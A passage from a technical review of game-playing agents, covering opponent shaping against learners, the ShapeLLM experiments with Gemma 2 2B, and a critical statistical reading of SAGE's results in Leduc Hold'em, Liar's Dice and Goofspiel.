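An opponent who knows that a player learns from the past can use that knowledge to plan its own moves. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what such an opponent can earn to the *Stackelberg value*, which is what it could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the player respond. In the buyer-seller game, if the seller commits to never selling below 62, the buyer can earn either 1 or nothing. A buyer who responds well to the record will learn to pay 62.

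Under mild assumptions, Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. In some games, an opponent can win even more from learners that choose whichever action has the best past average, such as the noisy version of fictitious play. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) attributes this weakness to "the force of memory". The opponent builds up a misleading record, then changes strategy while the learner is still responding to the old one.

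A no-regret learner is safer in zero-sum games, where Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can push its average payoff below the value of the game in the long run. They also prove that an opponent can't do better than the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner with only two actions.

### Training an agent to shape its opponent

An agent that plays a best response treats the opponent's strategy as fixed. In *opponent shaping*, the agent also considers how its moves will change what the opponent learns. It may accept a loss now if this teaches the opponent a habit that the agent can exploit later.

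Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained language models to do this with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players ran on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and learned by changing their weights through reinforcement learning. One was an ordinary learner and the other was the *shaper*:

| | Ordinary learner | Shaper |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Both players' last moves | Both players' last moves, plus counts of all earlier outcomes in the trial |
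| When it updates | After each 20-round game | After a trial of five games |
| What it tries to maximise | Its reward in one game | Its total reward over the trial |

If the shaper's moves in the first game change how the opponent plays in the fourth, the effect counts towards the shaper's reward. An ordinary learner's reward covers only one game, so it isn't rewarded for influencing later ones.

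Segura and colleagues used three competitive games. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 2 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both lose 5. The table shows average points per round after training, over five training runs (ten for the ordinary learners in Chicken).

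| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The shaper earned almost the maximum in every game, but not all of these results should be interpreted the same way. In Chicken, the shaper quickly stopped swerving, and the opponent learned to swerve, which is the best response to a player who won't. The shaper therefore won by committing first. When two ordinary learners played each other, one also ended up swerving while the other went straight, but which one swerved varied between runs.

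In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent kept cooperating while the shaper almost always defected. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. The opponent could have earned 1 point a round by defecting but earned only 0.10.

A no-regret learner would eventually have almost stopped cooperating, because cooperating earns a player 1 point less than defecting in every round, whatever the other player does. The ordinary learner may have become stuck cooperating because it rarely tried defecting and so had little chance to discover that defecting earned more points. In a related test, both players began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs they continued to do so until Segura and colleagues added a reward for exploration.

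It isn't clear how long the exploitation would last. Segura and colleagues found similar results in games of 50 and 100 rounds, but they ran these tests after training. If the opponent had continued to learn, it might eventually have started defecting.

The Matching Pennies result also depended on a weak opponent. The shaper won almost every round, so it must have predicted nearly every move, whereas an opponent that chose at random would have broken even on average. Some of the shaper's advantage may have come from learning faster, because its learning rate in this game was 2.4 times its opponent's. In the main prisoner's dilemma and Chicken experiments, its rate was a tenth of its opponent's, so faster learning can't explain those results.

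Segura and colleagues also checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave an ordinary learner counts of the outcomes so far in each game. The learner still averaged 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and about 0 in Matching Pennies. In Chicken it averaged 2.60, but this fell to 1.00 when different labels for the opponent's actions changed how the opponent initially played. The shaper reached 2.99 against the same opponent. Counts within a game therefore weren't enough to explain the shaper's advantage, but the shaper's counts also carried over between games. Giving an ordinary learner the same counts and training settings as the shaper would isolate the effect of maximising reward over the whole trial.

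Shaping can also help both players. In Stag Hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each, because they settled on hunting hares in 90% of runs. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96.

All of these opponents learned by changing their weights, and every move was a single token in a game with two choices. Agents such as Liu and colleagues' negotiator instead learn only from the transcripts in their prompts. A shaper might be able to influence them by creating misleading transcripts, for example by conceding early in several low-stakes negotiations before holding firm in a high-stakes one, but Segura and colleagues didn't test such agents.

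## SAGE and a direct comparison of the systems

Most of the systems described so far played different games, against different opponents and with different backbone models, so comparing their scores would be misleading. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues presented SAGE and compared it with Suspicion-Agent, Agent-Pro, EMO and Hypothetical Minds in the same three games. SAGE starts from a safer position than these systems because a program computes an equilibrium policy before play begins, and the language model departs from it only when something about the opponent suggests a better move.

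### The other two games and the opponents' styles

One of the three games is Leduc Hold'em. In Chen and colleagues' version of Liar's Dice, each player rolls two three-sided dice and hides them. The players take turns bidding on how many dice, counting both players' dice, show a given face. A bid of "2 × 3" claims that at least two dice show a 3. A 1 counts as any face. The next player must either make a higher bid or challenge. After a challenge, both players show their dice. If the bid was false, the bidder loses a die, and otherwise the challenger does. The last player with a die wins 1 point from the other.

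Bids in this game reveal little about a player's style. A hidden die counts as a 3 two thirds of the time, so an opening bid of 2 × 3 is true 4 times in 9 if none of the bidder's own dice support it, and 8 times in 9 if one does. An honest player and a bluffer can easily make the same bid and both be right.

In Goofspiel, each player holds bidding cards numbered 1 to 5. Five prizes, also worth 1 to 5, appear one at a time in random order. For each prize, both players choose a card in secret and then reveal it. The higher card takes the prize, a tie splits it, and both players discard the cards they used. The payoff is the difference in points. If an opponent always bids what the prize is worth, the best response is to bid one more than that on the prizes worth 1 to 4 and play the 1 on the prize worth 5, which wins 10 points to 5.

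Chen and colleagues set up six opponents for each game. Most of the Leduc styles have names that poker players use:

| Style | How it plays Leduc |
|---|---|
| Nit | Plays only kings, folds everything else and never bluffs |
| Tight-aggressive (TAG) | Plays kings and queens, and bets them hard |
| Loose-aggressive (LAG) | Bets and raises with many hands, and often bluffs |
| Maniac | Bets or raises whenever it can |
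| Calling station | Calls almost every bet and never raises |
| GTO ("game-theory optimal") | Plays the equilibrium policy |

The Liar's Dice opponents are a bluffer, an honest player, a player who challenges quickly, one who rarely challenges, a random player and an equilibrium player. Goofspiel also has a random player and an equilibrium player, along with four others. The "greedy" player spends its highest cards on the most valuable prizes, the "conservative" player never bids more than a prize is worth, the "sacrificial" player bids low on the largest remaining prize, and the "mirror" player bids exactly the prize's value. Language models play 12 of the 18 opponents by following a written description of the style, and simple programs play the rest.

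### How SAGE chooses a move

At each decision, SAGE works as follows:

1. Look up the equilibrium probabilities for the current position. Chen and colleagues computed them in advance with MCCFR.
2. List the probability of each of the six styles, as estimated after each of the last few games.
3. Find up to three similar positions from earlier in the match. For each one, have the model write up to two hypotheses about what it may have overlooked, such as "What if the opponent's bet after a check means a pair?"
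4. Prompt the model to start from the equilibrium probabilities, adjust them for the opponent's likely style, discard any hypothesis that doesn't fit the current game, and choose a move.

The program, not the language model, calculates the belief in step 2. Chen and colleagues found that when an agent reasons freely, its estimate of the chance of an opponent's move could range from 10% to 90% in identical situations. Calculating the belief avoids this inconsistency. It also means the belief doesn't depend on how well the model reads a long record. Sobotka and colleagues found that language models' internal representations of past play give too much weight to the first and most recent observations.

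Before the tests, Chen and colleagues ran practice games to build a statistical profile of each style. SAGE compares the opponent's play with these profiles after every game. The evidence differs between games:

- In Leduc, SAGE counts how often the opponent checks, bets, calls, raises and folds, with separate counts for when the opponent is facing a bet. It also uses how varied the opponent's actions are and which hands the opponent shows.
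- In Liar's Dice, it uses how often the opponent bids and challenges, how high and how fast the bids rise, and whether the opponent challenges low or high bids.
- In Goofspiel, it records which card the opponent bid for each prize, and scores a style by how likely that style was to make those bids.

SAGE calculates one belief from all the games so far and another from the last ten, then combines them:

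b(z) = 0.85 × b_all(z) + 0.15 × b_recent(z)

Here z is a style. If the probability of "nit" is 60% based on the whole record and 20% based on the last ten games, SAGE's combined estimate is 54%. All six styles start with equal probability. During the first ten games, both beliefs are based on the same games, so the ten-game belief adds no evidence until game 11.

The backbone is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Chen and colleagues switched off its thinking mode, which is on by default.

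### Results against the six styles

Each agent played 30 games in each seat against every style, for 360 games per agent in each game type. The table gives average payoffs, in chips for Leduc and points for the other games. The second and third rows show the plain model with one part of SAGE added.

| Agent | Leduc | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
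| Plain model with equilibrium policy | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
| Plain model with style belief | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 |
| MCCFR (equilibrium play) | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 |
| Suspicion-Agent | 0.717 | 0.222 | 2.247 |
| Agent-Pro | 0.478 | 0.472 | 1.875 |
| EMO | 0.319 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 0.817 | 0.472 | 2.836 |
| SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

SAGE had the highest payoff in Leduc and Liar's Dice, and Hypothetical Minds had the highest in Goofspiel. In Leduc, Agent-Pro and Suspicion-Agent earned less than the plain model, even though both were designed for poker.

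The Leduc ranking is uncertain, though. If the standard deviation of results is about 4 chips a game, the difference between two 360-game averages has a standard error of about 0.30 chips. SAGE leads the plain model by 0.36 chips and Agent-Pro trails it by 0.30, so both gaps are close to one standard error. Chen and colleagues' agents played 60 games against each opponent. Caen and colleagues played 9,000 hands of Leduc against each of theirs and gave their baseline the same deals. Their margin of error was 0.05 big blinds or less for ten of twelve opponents.

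SAGE's payoff exceeded MCCFR's by 0.23 in Leduc, 0.13 in Liar's Dice and 1.66 in Goofspiel. These differences measure how much SAGE gained by departing from equilibrium play, and only the one in Goofspiel is clearly larger than luck would produce. Most of the opponents are language models, so nobody can calculate how much of the available gain SAGE achieved.

Some of the Liar's Dice payoffs also look wrong. Every game ends with one player winning a point from the other, so the average payoff should equal twice the win rate minus 1. The figures for SAGE, Agent-Pro and Hypothetical Minds fit this rule. But EMO's 70.0% win rate should give a payoff of 0.40, not the reported 0.011, and Suspicion-Agent's 72.7% should give 0.45, not 0.222. The published numbers fit exactly if EMO finished only 10 of its 360 games, Suspicion-Agent finished 176, and the unfinished games counted as zero. Chen and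 colleagues don't explain the mismatch. If this reading is right, SAGE's lead over Suspicion-Agent was 0.04 points per finished game, not 0.27, and EMO's score mostly reflects software failures.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison between SAGE and the plain model on five Qwen3 backbones, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and SAGE did better with all of them in every game.

### Where the belief about the opponent helped

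Chen and colleagues removed one part of SAGE at a time and measured how much its average payoff fell:

| Part removed | Leduc | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Style belief | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Hypotheses from past games | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

SAGE's belief about its opponent helped a great deal in Goofspiel, but its effect in Leduc and Liar's Dice was too small to distinguish from zero. Adding the belief to the plain model produced a similar pattern, with gains of 0.61 in Goofspiel and 0.15 in Leduc, and a slight loss in Liar's Dice.

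Goofspiel reveals far more about an opponent than Leduc does. Each game shows four free choices by the opponent (the fifth card is forced), and SAGE sees exactly which prize each bid was for. In one Leduc match, SAGE had collected only 22 useful actions after 19 games. The Goofspiel styles also have obvious counters. Against the mirror, the plain model lost many points over 30 games and MCCFR gained modestly, while SAGE won steadily in all five repetitions of the match.

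In Leduc and Liar's Dice, the equilibrium policy contributed the most. This gain comes from sounder play, so the agent would have it even against an opponent it knew nothing about.

### Misread styles

SAGE correctly identified all six Goofspiel styles within about ten games. In Leduc, it usually mistook the maniac and the loose-aggressive player for each other. It still won heavily against the maniac, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the two styles are similar. A wrong label does little harm if the best response is the same as it would be for the right label.

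SAGE's mistakes did more harm in Liar's Dice. It consistently misclassified the player who rarely challenges as a random player, and earned less as a result. Its belief about the player who challenges quickly kept changing. In another match, it assigned a probability of 80.9% to "bluffer" when the opponent was the equilibrium player.

Chen and colleagues report that SAGE's beliefs became concentrated within fifteen games. But in two of the Leduc matches they analyse in detail, its beliefs were still widely spread after more games than that. After 19 games against a maniac, SAGE assigned a probability of 24.5% to "maniac" and 24.0% to "loose-aggressive". After 27 games against a calling station, it assigned only 29.6% to the correct style.

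### A change of style after 20 games

In a separate test, the opponent changed style at game 20 of a 40-game match. The table shows total winnings across both seats before and after the change. For the second row, Chen and colleagues replaced SAGE's belief with a Bayesian one that has no recent window.

| Agent | Leduc: TAG to calling station | Liar's Dice: bluffer to rare challenger | Goofspiel: greedy to conservative |
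|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | +4, then +19 | +10, then +24 | +62, then +236 |
| SAGE, no recent window | −24, then +17 | +16, then +10 | +11, then +46 |
| MCCFR | −5, then +15 | +18, then +24 | +15, then +92 |
| Plain model | −13, then +17 | +6, then −4 | +13, then +139 |

Over the whole match, SAGE won the most in Leduc and Goofspiel, while equilibrium play won the most in Liar's Dice, with 42 points to SAGE's 34. The Leduc and Liar's Dice differences could easily be luck. After the change in Leduc, all four agents won between 15 and 19 chips, so there is no evidence that SAGE adapted better than a player with no opponent model.

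Goofspiel provides better evidence. After the opponent changed styles, SAGE won 97 more points than the plain model, although every agent found the second style easier to beat. SAGE without the recent window won 93 fewer points than the plain model. It may have kept countering the greedy style after the opponent had abandoned it, which would mean that an outdated belief about the opponent left it worse off than having no belief.

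SAGE's own formula also responds slowly when an opponent changes style. Even if the last ten games point entirely to the new style, it doesn't become SAGE's top choice until the all-history belief in the old style falls below 59%. The prompt lists the beliefs from several recent games, so the model could detect the trend earlier. But the opponent's long-run averages might also resemble a third style that the opponent never played.

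### A bluff on weak evidence

Chen and colleagues use a Leduc hand, which they call Case A, to illustrate reasoning from a belief about the opponent. SAGE held a jack and the public card was a king. Both players had checked before the king appeared, and the opponent had just checked again. The pot held 2 chips, and SAGE could check or bet 4. The equilibrium policy was to check 99.3% of the time.

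SAGE bet. The model's output described the opponent as probably a nit (a very cautious player) who would fold without a king. The opponent folded, so SAGE won the pot.

In the third game of the match, SAGE's estimate of its opponent's style was still close to uniform. It assigned 17.6% to "nit" and 17.3% to "tight-aggressive", while a uniform guess over the six styles would assign 16.7% to each. The record's folder name suggests that the opponent was playing the tight-aggressive role.

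If a called bluff always loses and checking wins nothing, a bet of 4 into a pot of 2 is profitable only when the opponent folds with a probability f that satisfies:

2f − 4(1 − f) > 0, so f > 2/3

Checking is actually worth a little, since SAGE would split the pot with another jack, so the true requirement is slightly higher.

The opponent could hold any of the four remaining cards: a jack, two queens or a king. A nit is instructed to fold the jack and the queens, which means folding 75% of the time. A tight-aggressive player folds only the jack, or 25% of the time. A calling station and a maniac don't fold. Even if the other two styles folded as often as the nit, the average over six equally likely styles would be about 42%, far below two thirds.

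The opponent's two checks were a better reason to bluff, because they made a king less likely. But the equilibrium policy already accounts for those checks, and it almost never bets here. SAGE treated a style with a probability of 17.6% as certain, even though its prompt included a full list of probabilities. This is the same mistake as acting on only the most likely hidden state.

The win doesn't show that SAGE models its opponents accurately because, as Kingston and colleagues point out, poor decisions still win some hands under uncertainty. SAGE records a prediction of the opponent's next action with every move, so Chen and colleagues could have tested this directly by scoring those predictions.

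Li and Huang require much stronger evidence. Their agent leaves equilibrium play only after a statistical test confirms that the opponent differs from equilibrium. It first runs the test after 40 hands, so in a 30-game match it would never leave equilibrium play. They estimate that confirming a rise in an action's frequency from 10% to 28% takes around 1,000 observations. SAGE's opponents are much more extreme than that, so an agent can reasonably act sooner, but not after two games, while its belief is still nearly uniform.

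A similar bet can be correct when the belief is strong. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, SAGE held a king with a queen on the table and was certain that it faced a calling station. The opponent would hold a jack half the time, a queen a quarter of the time and a king a quarter of the time. Since a calling station calls with all of them, a bet of 4 earns an extra chip on average:

0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = +1

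Equilibrium play checks in this position 99.6% of the time because most opponents would fold the jacks. Against an opponent who folds them, the bet loses a chip on average, so it is profitable only if the chance of facing someone who calls with a jack is above 50%. SAGE made the same bet in the match where it assigned a 29.6% probability to its opponent being a "calling station". That probability was too low to justify the bet unless some of the other styles would also have called with jacks.

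### Direct matches between SAGE and the other agents

In all of these tests, the six styles SAGE could choose from were the six styles it faced. The right answer was always on the list, and SAGE had a profile of it from practice games. Direct matches against other agents are harder, since none of those agents was playing an assigned style. The table gives SAGE's average payoff over 60 games:

| Opponent | Leduc | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
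|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | +1.75 | +0.37 | +1.22 |
| Plain model with equilibrium policy | −2.97 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Plain model with style belief | −0.47 | 0.00 | +1.53 |
| MCCFR | +0.50 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Suspicion-Agent | −0.25 | +0.37 | +2.65 |
| Agent-Pro | −0.30 | 0.00 | +1.17 |
| EMO | +0.08 | −0.43 | +1.35 |
| Hypothetical Minds | −1.65 | 0.00 | +1.38 |

In Goofspiel, SAGE beat every agent that didn't follow the equilibrium policy, including Hypothetical Minds, which had earned more than SAGE against the six styles. In Leduc, SAGE lost to half of its ten opponents.

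The MCCFR player is very close to equilibrium, so SAGE's profit of half a chip a game against it must be almost entirely luck. Most of the Leduc results are no larger than that, so luck could explain them too.

The loss of 2.97 chips a game is too large to explain this way. SAGE won only 5 of the 60 games, and folding every hand would have lost at most 1 chip a game. The opponent was the plain model with SAGE's equilibrium policy but no belief or hypotheses, and SAGE labelled it a maniac throughout. SAGE may have kept calling strong bets that it took for bluffs, although Chen and colleagues don't analyse the match.

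Equilibrium play would have broken even on average, so SAGE's strategy in that match was highly exploitable. The equilibrium policy is only advice in the prompt, and nothing limits how far the model can stray from it, as a restricted response or safe exploitation would. Li and Huang's program takes about 3 milliseconds to calculate the exploitability of a Leduc strategy, but it requires the probability of every action in every situation, and SAGE produces only one move at a time.

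EMO won 43 of its 60 games of Liar's Dice against SAGE, which is another reason to doubt EMO's very low score against the six styles.

### Token costs

SAGE used far fewer tokens than the older systems, mainly because a program estimates the opponent's style and finds the equilibrium policy. The table shows the average number of tokens per game.

| Agent | Leduc | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
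| Plain model | 1,823 | 3,265 | 2,904 |
| SAGE | 4,568 | 10,837 | 15,868 |
| Suspicion-Agent | 25,288 | 122,853 | 86,889 |
| Agent-Pro | 31,790 | 48,236 | 42,321 |
| EMO | 61,212 | 117,748 | 152,272 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 81,671 | 543,649 | 645,656 |

Hypothetical Minds spent 87% to 95% of its tokens on the history of past games. It narrowly led SAGE in Goofspiel but used 41 times as many tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists off-peak prices for V4 Flash of $0.22 per million new input tokens and $0.66 per million output tokens. At those prices, a game of Goofspiel costs at most about 1 cent with SAGE and between 14 and 43 cents with Hypothetical Minds. These figures exclude the computing needed to solve each game in advance.

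SAGE's token use was poorly matched to its results. Material from past games, including the hypotheses, took up 35% of its tokens in Leduc and 63% in Goofspiel, but in both games removing the hypotheses lowered its payoff less than removing the belief did.

The plain model used few tokens partly because its thinking mode was off. Letting it think until it had used as many tokens as SAGE would have been a harder test of SAGE, and would have shown how much of SAGE's advantage a newer thinking model can get without a scaffold.

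### How far the comparison extends

Chen and colleagues built their own versions of the rival systems, so a poor score may reflect the adaptation rather than the original idea. EMO is the clearest example, because Yu and colleagues designed it for games with several opponents and a two-player card game has only one. Agent-Pro's original method depends on replaying lost hands against the same opponents, which a 30-game match doesn't allow.

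SAGE depends on games small enough for a computer to solve. Chen and colleagues tested two substitutes for the equilibrium policy in Leduc that need less computation. SAGE earned 0.825 chips a game with an MCCFR policy trained only until its exploitability fell below 0.5 chips, and 0.842 with a simple search program. Both results are close to the plain model's 0.778 and well below the 1.139 that SAGE earned with the nearly exact policy. The differences could be due to chance, but they agree with the other Leduc results, in which a good equilibrium policy helped more than the belief about the opponent. SAGE might keep little of its advantage in a game as large as Texas Hold'em, where a nearly exact policy is much harder to obtain.
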